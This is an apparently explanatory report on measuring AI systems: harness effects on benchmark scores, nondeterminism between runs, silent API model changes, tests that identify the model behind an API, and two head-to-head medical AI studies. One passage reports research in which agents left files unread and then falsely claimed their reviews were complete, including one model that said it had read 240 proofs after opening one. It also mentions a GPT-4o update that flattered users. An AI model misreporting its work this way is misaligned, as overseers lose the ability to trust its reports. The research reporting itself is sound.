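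By the same conversion, the harness would explain about 0.7% of the variance in single outcomes in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A harness can therefore explain less than 1% of that variance and still move a score by ten points, so the 0.3% in SWE-Bench Pro V2 does not show that harnesses are unimportant.

To compare the studies fairly, we can split the average scores from all of them in the same way:

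| Study | Models and harnesses | Model, % | Harness, % | Interaction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 and 3 | 80 | 9 | 11 |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 and 3 | 94 | 2 | 4 |

*Shares of the variance in average scores, calculated from the published results. Chance variation between runs is included in all three shares.*

The disagreement remains, so the scale of measurement explains only part of it. The choice of models explains another part. The four models that Liu and Han ran on the larger set scored from about 69% to 94% on average, a range that would outweigh almost any harness effect. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, most of the model share comes from Inkling, which trails the other two by about 8 points. Without Inkling, all the scores are within 2.1 points of one another, and chance could account for most of the remaining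 variation.

These results therefore don't refute the claim about comparable models, but they show how much it depends on what counts as comparable. When two models' scores are close enough, even a modest harness effect is larger than the difference between them.

The choice of harnesses matters too. Liu and Han, and Dan and colleagues, used finished products, while Zhang and colleagues built a deliberately weak, minimal harness. Its simplicity alone can't explain its weak results, because mini-SWE-agent is also very simple and performs well. The 50-step limit may have made the minimal harness look worse, since an agent that wastes steps runs out sooner. On the 45 hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

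Comparing a wider selection of harnesses reveals wider gaps. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and similar harnesses on 350 real programming problems in eight languages. The revised version covers seven harnesses and three models, with three runs of each combination. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 71.5% and 81.7% depending on the harness, whereas it scored between 80.9% and 84.3% in the three products that Liu and Han tested on their larger set. For Qwen 3.6-flash, the gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points.

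This time one harness, Hermes Agent, had the highest average score with all three models. Whether one harness is generally better than another evidently depends on which harnesses are compared. For the firm with the spreadsheet agent, moving from one mature harness to another may therefore change the agent's score little, while a home-made harness could still lower it by ten points or more.

### When the best harness depends on the model

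Averages over several models can hide large effects on each one. Yuchen Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, gave agents 98 tasks based on real laboratory research. Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
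| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

*Average scores out of 100, from *SciWorkBench*.*

The effect of the harness depends on the model, so reporting only averages would make it look as if the harness makes no difference. The two harnesses average 37.1 and 37.2 across the four models. The model accounts for 47% of the variance, the interaction between model and harness for 53%, and the harness alone for almost none. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash comes last of the four in Claude Code, but in Codex it is level with Seed2.1 Pro and ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash.

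There are no repeat runs to compare these figures with, and another AI agent graded the answers using instructions written by experts, so some of the differences may be noise. However, the effects for GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each kept the same direction across biology, chemistry and materials science, and physics, while the effect for Seed2.1 Pro did not.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a similar pattern in web browsing. Its Princeton-led team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. The team also reports that two agents scored within two points of each other on that benchmark, though one cost $1,577 to run and the other $171. The two agents used different models as well as different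 harnesses, so the harness alone may not explain the extra cost.

On two other benchmarks, the team compared specialised harnesses with a general one that used the same prompts and tools for every benchmark. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on the small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

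This is encouraging for anyone building an agent for one kind of work, but those specialised harnesses were built for the type of task tested, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The later Microsoft-led study of office tasks found that newer models did better with a shell than with specialised tools.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a larger set of the leaderboard's results to ask whether different harnesses rank the same models in the same order. Their measure, which we can call *inter-harness reliability*, is near 1 if two harnesses agree closely about the relative strength of the models and near 0 if the results in one say almost nothing about the results in the other. With a large number of tasks, it is approximately:

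model variance / (model variance + interaction variance)

The invented table gives 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. The formula omits the harness part, 49, because a harness that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The full version adds terms for how each model's performance varies from task to task, and it measures variance in log-odds instead of percentage points.

On the nine benchmarks, inter-harness reliability ranged from 0.15 for Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, but the two intervals do not overlap. A ranking of models from one harness is therefore much more likely to hold with other harnesses on some benchmarks than on others.

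Hardy and colleagues also reported reliability separately for ranking complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, and for ranking the models themselves. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models. The same results can therefore be excellent evidence about which system to buy but poor evidence about which model is stronger.

Adding more tasks would not solve this. Even with an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by less than 0.1 on any benchmark, and on Online Mind2Web it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks measure each model's performance in the same few harnesses more precisely, without showing how it would perform in others.

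In the pooled analysis, the probability that scores vary more overall between models than between harnesses is about 50%.

### How well the harness is connected to the test

A harness can also score badly because of its *adapter*, the software that connects it to the benchmark. SWE-bench grades a *patch*, a text file that lists the exact lines to remove and add, rather than an agent's explanation of how to fix a bug. General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw do not normally produce patches.

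Zheng and colleagues measured the adapter's effect by running OpenClaw on the same model, GLM 5.1, with two different adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model received the bug report and instructions to write the patch in its final answer. With the full adapter, the agent received instructions to edit the files directly, and the adapter generated the patch from those changes. The score was 19.1% with the minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. When the team repeated the experiment three times for the revised paper, the scores averaged 19.3% and 71.2%.

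Most failures with the minimal adapter came from formatting errors in the patch. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable even if the proposed fix is correct. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% of patches had this problem. The full adapter also prepared the files, gave more detailed instructions and removed stray files from the patch. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

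Liu and Han take the two scores as a sign that the 27.4-point spread between five harnesses in the original version of the paper partly reflects how well each harness was connected to the benchmark. But Zheng and colleagues used the minimal adapter only in the separate test of OpenClaw, and all five harnesses in the main comparison had full adapters. The two scores show how much a poor connection can lower performance, but not that poor connections caused the spread. They could still have contributed, because each harness needed some adapter code of its own and the quality of that code could vary.

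A tester comparing a coding agent with a chat product can easily recreate the minimal adapter by accident. If the agent edits the files directly while ChatGPT has to write a patch for the tester to copy from the chat window, part of the agent's lead will come from the difference in format.

A harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a harness that told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark graded as a wrong answer.

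A more serious fault may have inflated scores on TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. The official harness included real test examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only by analysing the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the results.

A harness may handle so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Yonghong Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this for ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

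The original scoring was also faulty because it checked the form of the submission but did not compare the records with the correct ones. Even with corrected scoring, all seven models in the follow-up experiment still tied as long as the harness did the work. When the models had to do the work themselves and the scoring checked the records, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero.

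The firm could build something similar for its sales workbooks. If the harness finds the food columns, adds them up and gives the model only the total to report, almost any model will get the right answer. A high score would then be good evidence that the agent can do the job, but it would not distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

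## Can the comparison be repeated?

Suppose the firm with the spreadsheet agent tests it and ChatGPT on 100 sales workbooks. The agent gets 62 right and ChatGPT gets 50. Someone checking this result could *repeat the run*, putting the same workbooks through the same two systems that afternoon. They could *reproduce the study* a year later, using the published tasks, models and settings. Or they could *confirm the conclusion* on the current versions of both systems, to learn whether the agent still does better.

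A repeated run may give a different score by chance alone. Reproducing the comparison may be impossible because the systems no longer exist, as happened with GPT-4 and its plugins. Researchers can still test the conclusion on newer systems, but that produces a finding about those systems and can't show whether the old result was right.

### Chance differences between runs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then draws one token at random, favouring high scores. At temperature T, the probability of drawing token i, which has score zᵢ, is:

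P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If a model is choosing between only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, it picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. An early choice can change everything that follows, for example if the agent starts adding up the columns in text instead of writing code.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Each addition is rounded, so a different order can slightly shift the tokens' scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, which one scores higher can change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks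 and found that the probabilities of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) cites an experiment in which the open model Qwen3 235B produced 80 different responses in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

Some software lets users fix the *seed*, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found no way to do this in Claude Code, Codex and the other commercial coding agents they tested, or in the APIs behind them. Nobody can reproduce one of their runs exactly, so they gave each model 20 attempts at each task and reported how the results varied.

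### How alike are two runs of an agent?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured which parts of an agent's behaviour change between runs. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to calculate the total value of the electronics in stock. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so they could not cause any differences between runs.

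To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer list)

If one run searches the product list once and then calculates, while another searches twice and then calculates, their lists of tool calls differ by one change. The longer list has three entries, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90). The inputs the agents gave the tools varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

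Vague requests made agents less consistent. The overlap in tool inputs was 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for the more specific tasks. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

Agents that used similar sequences of tools also succeeded more often. Combinations of model and task with a similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Differences in tool inputs had no detectable relationship with success. Yagubyan proposes using tool similarity to judge reliability without an answer key. However, the grading rules required the agent to call particular tools, so part of the relationship comes from the grading itself. The study also used models that are now old, a single temperature, and only three or four tasks of each kind. Real tools may add variation, since a web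 search can return different pages on different days.

### How certain is a twelve-point lead?

The firm's two scores leave out some useful information, because both systems worked on the same 100 workbooks. Here are the full results of this invented test:

| | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| Agent wrong | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

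Let n be the number of workbooks, b the number that only the agent got right and c the number that only ChatGPT got right. The lead is (b − c)/n = (20 − 8)/100, or 12 points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance might move it, is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 1.44) / 100 = 0.052

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lead, from about 2 to 22 points. The agent is probably better, although its advantage could be very small.

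If a tester wrongly treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of workbooks, the standard error would be:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) = 0.070

The interval would then run from about −2 to 26 points, and the tester would conclude that the systems might be equally good. This calculation does not account for some workbooks being easy for both systems and others being hard for both. The paired calculation does, but readers can do it only if the firm publishes the four counts in the table or the result for each workbook.

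Both calculations use one run per workbook. The paired interval allows for luck in those runs, but it can't show how much of the uncertainty comes from luck and how much from the choice of workbooks. If ChatGPT gets workbook 14 wrong once, it might always get it wrong, or it might get it right nine times out of ten. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two:

variance of the lead = (task variance + run variance / r) / n

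Here r is the number of times each system attempts each workbook. With one attempt, the two variances add up to 0.2656 in our example, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

Liu and Han found that two runs of an unchanged coding agent disagreed on about 13% of hard tasks. If a system succeeds with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single run. If the 13% figure applies to both of our systems, the run variance is therefore 0.065 for each and 0.13 for the two together, about half of the total variance. If the firm repeated the whole test on the same workbooks, the lead would typically change by about 5 points. With five attempts per workbook and the same average lead, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 20 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from having only 100 workbooks.

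These formulas assume that chance affects each workbook separately. They don't cover a change that affects many workbooks at once, such as an update to ChatGPT halfway through the test.

### When the system itself changes

Aliases make such changes easy to miss, because the tester's code stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues, the Princeton team that compared ChatGPT with its API, also found that one API endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) had reversed its behaviour within two months. In October 2025, they tested GPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest and compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark on which they had based their study. They used the same 14 opening messages, with GPT-5 as the grader.

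In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one, but in October the helpful ones outweighed the harmful ones by a similar margin. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the results for GPT-4o through the API were about the same on both dates, so a change in the test or the grading is an unlikely explanation. A study of "GPT-5 through the API" in August could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from the same study in October, though the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

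In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Chauvin and colleagues note that those versions were explicitly different, so the study is evidence about how model behaviour changes between versions, not about hidden changes to a fixed version.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for hidden changes by sending hourly requests to 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a one in five chance of changing during a three-month study. But the rate varied greatly between providers, and 34 of the 37 changes affected open models, which many companies host. None affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This is good evidence that dated snapshots can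 remain stable, although the method flagged only large, sudden shifts. None of the providers the team contacted confirmed a change.

Changes can also come from the software around the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that worsened Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The version of Grok on the social network X also ran with altered system prompts three times that year. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it after a week. Results from a test run that week would be for a version that was soon unavailable, even though the name GPT-4o stayed in use.

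The company that hosts an open model can also affect the results. Smyth and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to review sets of files containing planted defects. It missed 61% of the defects through one host, Baidu, and 42% through another, Novita, with 50 runs on each. In ChatGPT, account-level routing can similarly change results without any update.

A retired model may still appear to be available. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Researchers can still download the old model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it on other hardware. Outsiders cannot do this when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google withdraws a closed model.

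### Testing which model an API is serving

A model's name doesn't prove its identity, so several teams have tried to identify models from their answers. The best-known method is from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). It compares replies from the API under test with replies from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date, to check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

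In the main version of the test, each system continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia about ten times each. The software compares pairs of replies to the same passage and counts the positions where both have the same token or character. It then calculates a distance:

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two replies from the reference match at 30 positions on average, as do two replies from the API, but a reference reply and an API reply match at only 22. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

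To test whether a distance of 16 is larger than chance would produce, the software can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 16 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

With about ten replies per passage, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included compressed weights and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different replies from the weights Meta had published. One endpoint's replies differed from the original model's by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Different replies don't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since the two were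 only moderately related on a coding benchmark.

Parikh's method is simpler and tries to identify which model is answering. It uses requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give similar answers, but a model that gives an unusual answer tends to repeat it. If other models say "lavender" and one says "petrichor", that model will probably say it again. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then looked for the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With forty answers, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for a random guess.

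Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints offering 13 open models, and 92 matched the advertised model. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, a different company's model, and returned the name Gemma 4 when asked what model it was.

The billing records from this work also show that a model may receive more text than the user's API request contains. The same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 and several other models had the current date although Parikh had not supplied it. Parikh sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many providers, so either OpenRouter or the model's developer could have added the extra context. A model that receives the date gets a slightly different input each day.

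### Could these tests work on a chat website?

Some of the most sensitive methods for detecting model changes can't be used on chat products. Chauvin and colleagues monitored models hourly using token probabilities, which a chat product doesn't show. Their later method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, so that a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. It found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. But it requires setting the temperature and seeing the first token the model produces, and a chat website usually allows neither.

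Other methods need only text. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They send five such prompts 50 times each and use a chi-squared test to check whether the choices follow the same pattern as those from a trusted API. The test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they examined most closely. Entering 250 prompts by hand would be tedious, but Parikh's 40 questions could fit into an hour.

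The larger problem is that a difference between ChatGPT's answers and the API's doesn't prove that the models differ. Miao and colleagues warn that their test can't distinguish a different model from hidden instructions, retrieval or tools. Chat products add all three. Even a one-line system prompt reduced accuracy in Parikh's study by 6 to 16 points, and ChatGPT's is much longer. Parikh also cites a study in which added prompts caused the test by Gao and colleagues to reject 67% of endpoints that were serving the right model.

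Two other methods may be less affected by added instructions. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test remained accurate when the surrounding software changed, and it found inconsistencies in 7 of 28 resold API endpoints. On a chat website, the tester would have to turn off web search, because otherwise the product could look up the facts. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in identifying the underlying model from conversations. Detecting a change of system prompt was harder and worked much better with 50 conversations than with one.

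In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify the model behind a coding agent from its behaviour instead of its text. They look at, for example, whether the agent tests its changes and how it recovers from a failed command. They picked the right model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time. But they had to collect separate reference runs for each harness, and nobody outside OpenAI can run other models in ChatGPT's harness to collect them.

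A more realistic use of these tests on a chat website is to compare the product with itself over time. The firm could ask ChatGPT Parikh's 40 questions twice on the first day of its study, each in a new chat with memory off, and again on the last day. The two sets from the first day would show how much the answers vary by chance. If the last day's answers differed from the first day's by much more than that, it would suggest that the model or its instructions had changed, which could affect the scores. Similar answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because one-word replies wouldn't show a change in how ChatGPT reads spreadsheets.

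### Collecting answers from a website

The Princeton researchers had to test ChatGPT by hand. Research assistants copied every message between the simulated user and the website for 28 conversations of 20 turns each, or 560 exchanges. The team still lists the small number of conversations as a limitation. The firm's test, with five attempts per workbook, would need 500 separate chats. At three minutes each, they would take 25 hours, and testers could easily upload the wrong file or copy an incomplete answer.

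Software like the Stanford team's avoids this work, but a business customer bound by OpenAI's ban on automatic data extraction could not use it without permission. Because only some researchers may use this method, it is harder to check independently.

When a tester reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may switch to another model partway through the test. An API that receives too many requests normally returns an error, and the program can wait and try again. Testers who stop before ChatGPT's limit have to spread the work over several days or weeks, which gives the provider more time to change the product. Paying for several accounts speeds up the work, but the accounts may not all get the same version.

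API users face restrictions too. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. Chauvin and colleagues had been requesting one token at a time to keep their monitoring cheap.

### What a saved transcript preserves

The Princeton team could detect the reversal in GPT-5 only because SpiralBench's August results still existed. They could not have rerun the test on the August version of the alias. Saved transcripts likewise let later researchers check the original grading, count refusals or look for leaked answers in the cited pages, even after the product is no longer available.

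Regrading the same reports can show how much a result depends on the grader. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether agents had been honest about incomplete reviews. They later had it judge the same 774 reports eight times each, without rerunning the agents. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports.

A transcript that contains only the final answer is much less useful, because agents often misreport what they did. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either falsely claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs and then reported that it had read all 240 in full. The researchers could detect these misreports because they had saved every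 tool call and its result.

Chat products rarely provide a complete record, but testers can save the uploaded file, the full conversation, any visible code and citations, and the files the product returns. However, a transcript cannot show whether ChatGPT would give the same answer again.

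## Do purpose-built systems beat general models in head-to-head tests?

In June 2026, two groups of medical researchers reported head-to-head tests with opposite results. Both tested OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature, against general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A team from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that the general models did better on all three of its question sets. In the other study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers, even though two of the three general models were newer.

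Both groups tested the general models through APIs with web search turned on, not through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude chat products. They therefore compared OpenEvidence, a finished product, with models that had a search tool and little else around them. Outsiders can't inspect OpenEvidence's model or retrieval system.

### The study that favoured general models

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI comes with a subscription to the medical reference service UpToDate, which costs about $699 a year.

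The team ran the general models in February 2026 at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and recorded the dated snapshot for GPT-5.2. The specialised tools had no public API, so the researchers entered every question by hand in a browser. They published their own prompts but could not see the tools' hidden instructions or retrieval settings.

The team used three sets of questions. They drew 500 at random from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another 500 came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which graders mark against criteria written by physicians. The last 100 were queries that NYU Langone clinicians had sent to the hospital's internal GPT service during routine care.

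EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores on the public benchmarks. On MedQA, Gemini led with 97.4%, and all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The gap between Gemini and OpenEvidence is 39 questions out of 500. The other two sets gave these results:

| System | HealthBench, % | Real queries, average from 1 to 4 |
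|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | 3.17 |

*Results of the study by Vishwanath and colleagues.*

Twelve clinicians graded the answers to the real queries for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, as a free alternative that any clinician might use. AI Overview scored 3.27, about the same as the two specialised tools.

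Three of the twelve clinicians graded each answer, and they often disagreed, though usually by a single point. Their agreement on individual answers was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet all twelve ranked the general models above the specialised tools. This is possible because each clinician graded about 150 answers, roughly 25 from each system, and averaging 25 grades removes much of the noise in individual grades.

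OpenEvidence's weakest area was clarity, where it averaged 2.84. The team sorted graders' notes explaining low scores into one or more of seven categories of complaint. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers. It also had the most complaints about missing safety-critical information (12 of 33) and tied with Google's AI Overview for the most about incomplete content (15 each out of 55). These counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards. The systems did not differ significantly in how often graders flagged harmful content or invented facts.

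UpToDate refused 19% of the real queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models refused between 1% and 3%. How much this lowered UpToDate's average score of 3.17 depends on how the refusals were scored. If each one counted as 1, the lowest score, the answers it did give averaged (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68, about as good as the general models' answers. If refusals were left out of the average, its answers averaged 3.17, which is worse than the general models' answers.

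### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

The journal's published reviewer reports and the researchers' replies show that the physician grading was not part of the original study. The first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only MedQA and HealthBench to compare the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

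One reviewer called that design circular because OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model (GPT-4.1) was the only grader, and another OpenAI model came first. In response, the researchers added the real queries and replaced the single HealthBench grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer pointed out that these three models were also among those being compared. The researchers agreed that some circularity remained, and in the final paper they treat the physicians' grades as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

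The HealthBench scores give some support to this worry. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on OpenAI's benchmark but came second to Gemini on the real queries. However, OpenAI's involvement can't easily explain why Gemini and Claude also beat OpenEvidence on HealthBench by more than 14 points.

The reviewers also objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models might have seen the questions in training. Models with search can also look up the answers, as the earlier test of Gemini Deep Research on MedQA showed. The general models still led on the real queries, which had never been public, so contamination can't explain the whole result, but it may have widened the gaps on the public benchmarks.

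The revision also created a timing problem for those benchmarks. The team replaced the general models with newer ones, but the specialised tools' answers to the MedQA and HealthBench questions dated from September to November 2025, three to five months before the general models' answers. For the real queries, the team tested all the systems in February 2026.

A reviewer argued that comparing browser answers from the specialised tools with API answers from the general models can't isolate the effect of specialisation, because a website may add instructions, shorten answers or apply its own safety rules. The researchers accepted this but said they had no choice, since the specialised tools had no public API. They decided against testing the general models in a browser too, because that would add more unknown settings without revealing those of the specialised tools. They also noted that hospitals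 can and often do use general models through an API, but can't use the specialised tools that way.

The reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined because clinicians who use OpenEvidence have to read its answers as they come, and a confusing layout is a real disadvantage. This is sound reasoning for choosing a product, but leaving the formats unmatched means that a low grade may reflect the layout rather than the medical content.

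According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper after it was published and called for a public apology. The company alleged that the researchers had requested an API to power an in-house medical AI and published the study after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require.

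OpenEvidence also argued that the benchmarks were unreliable, citing contamination first, in a critique that Kucharski discusses in *Benchmark bickering*. The objection has merit, but it applies equally to the company's own results. In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

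UpToDate objected to the real queries, calling the sample "limited" and "non-reproducible", and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. The team had published its grading criteria and some sample questions, but not the full set. But two outside experts Spichak interviewed found the real queries the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that general models are more fluent and conversational, which could help them when clinicians grade the whole answer.

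In a formal reply also published in *Nature Medicine*, "Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison", Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati's main objection is that the benchmarks were too narrow to support the paper's conclusion. The original researchers had already partly conceded this point during peer review. They limited their claim about general models to "particular tasks", removed a statement that the distinction between clinical and general models might become artificial, and stopped comparing the two groups as categories, since the study had only two specialised tools.

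### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers tested all four systems through APIs, and OpenEvidence gave them access to its own. The general models ran with web search, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, and each set its own amount of reasoning. They received each question with little instruction on how to answer a clinician. OpenEvidence's API had no version number, so the test date, 15 June 2026, is the only record of which version the team tested.

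US physicians submitted the questions to OpenEvidence's own platform during one week of June. The team sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, excluding follow-up questions and requests for tasks such as translation. Claude Opus 4.6 then lightly reworded them to protect privacy. Examples include what size separates a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass, and whether *H. pylori* testing should be routine in patients with gastric cancer. Of the 3,600 sampled questions, 620 received at least one rating.

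The graders were 149 practising physicians from 36 states, who judged answers to questions from their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without system names, and chose the better one or rated them about equal on each of five criteria. Two-thirds saw only the answers' text, and the rest also saw the citations.

For each pair of systems, Feng and colleagues calculated a *win difference*:

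win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. They rated the other 40.3% about equal. A system's overall score is its average win difference against the other three. The main results, from physicians who saw only the text, were:

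| System | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
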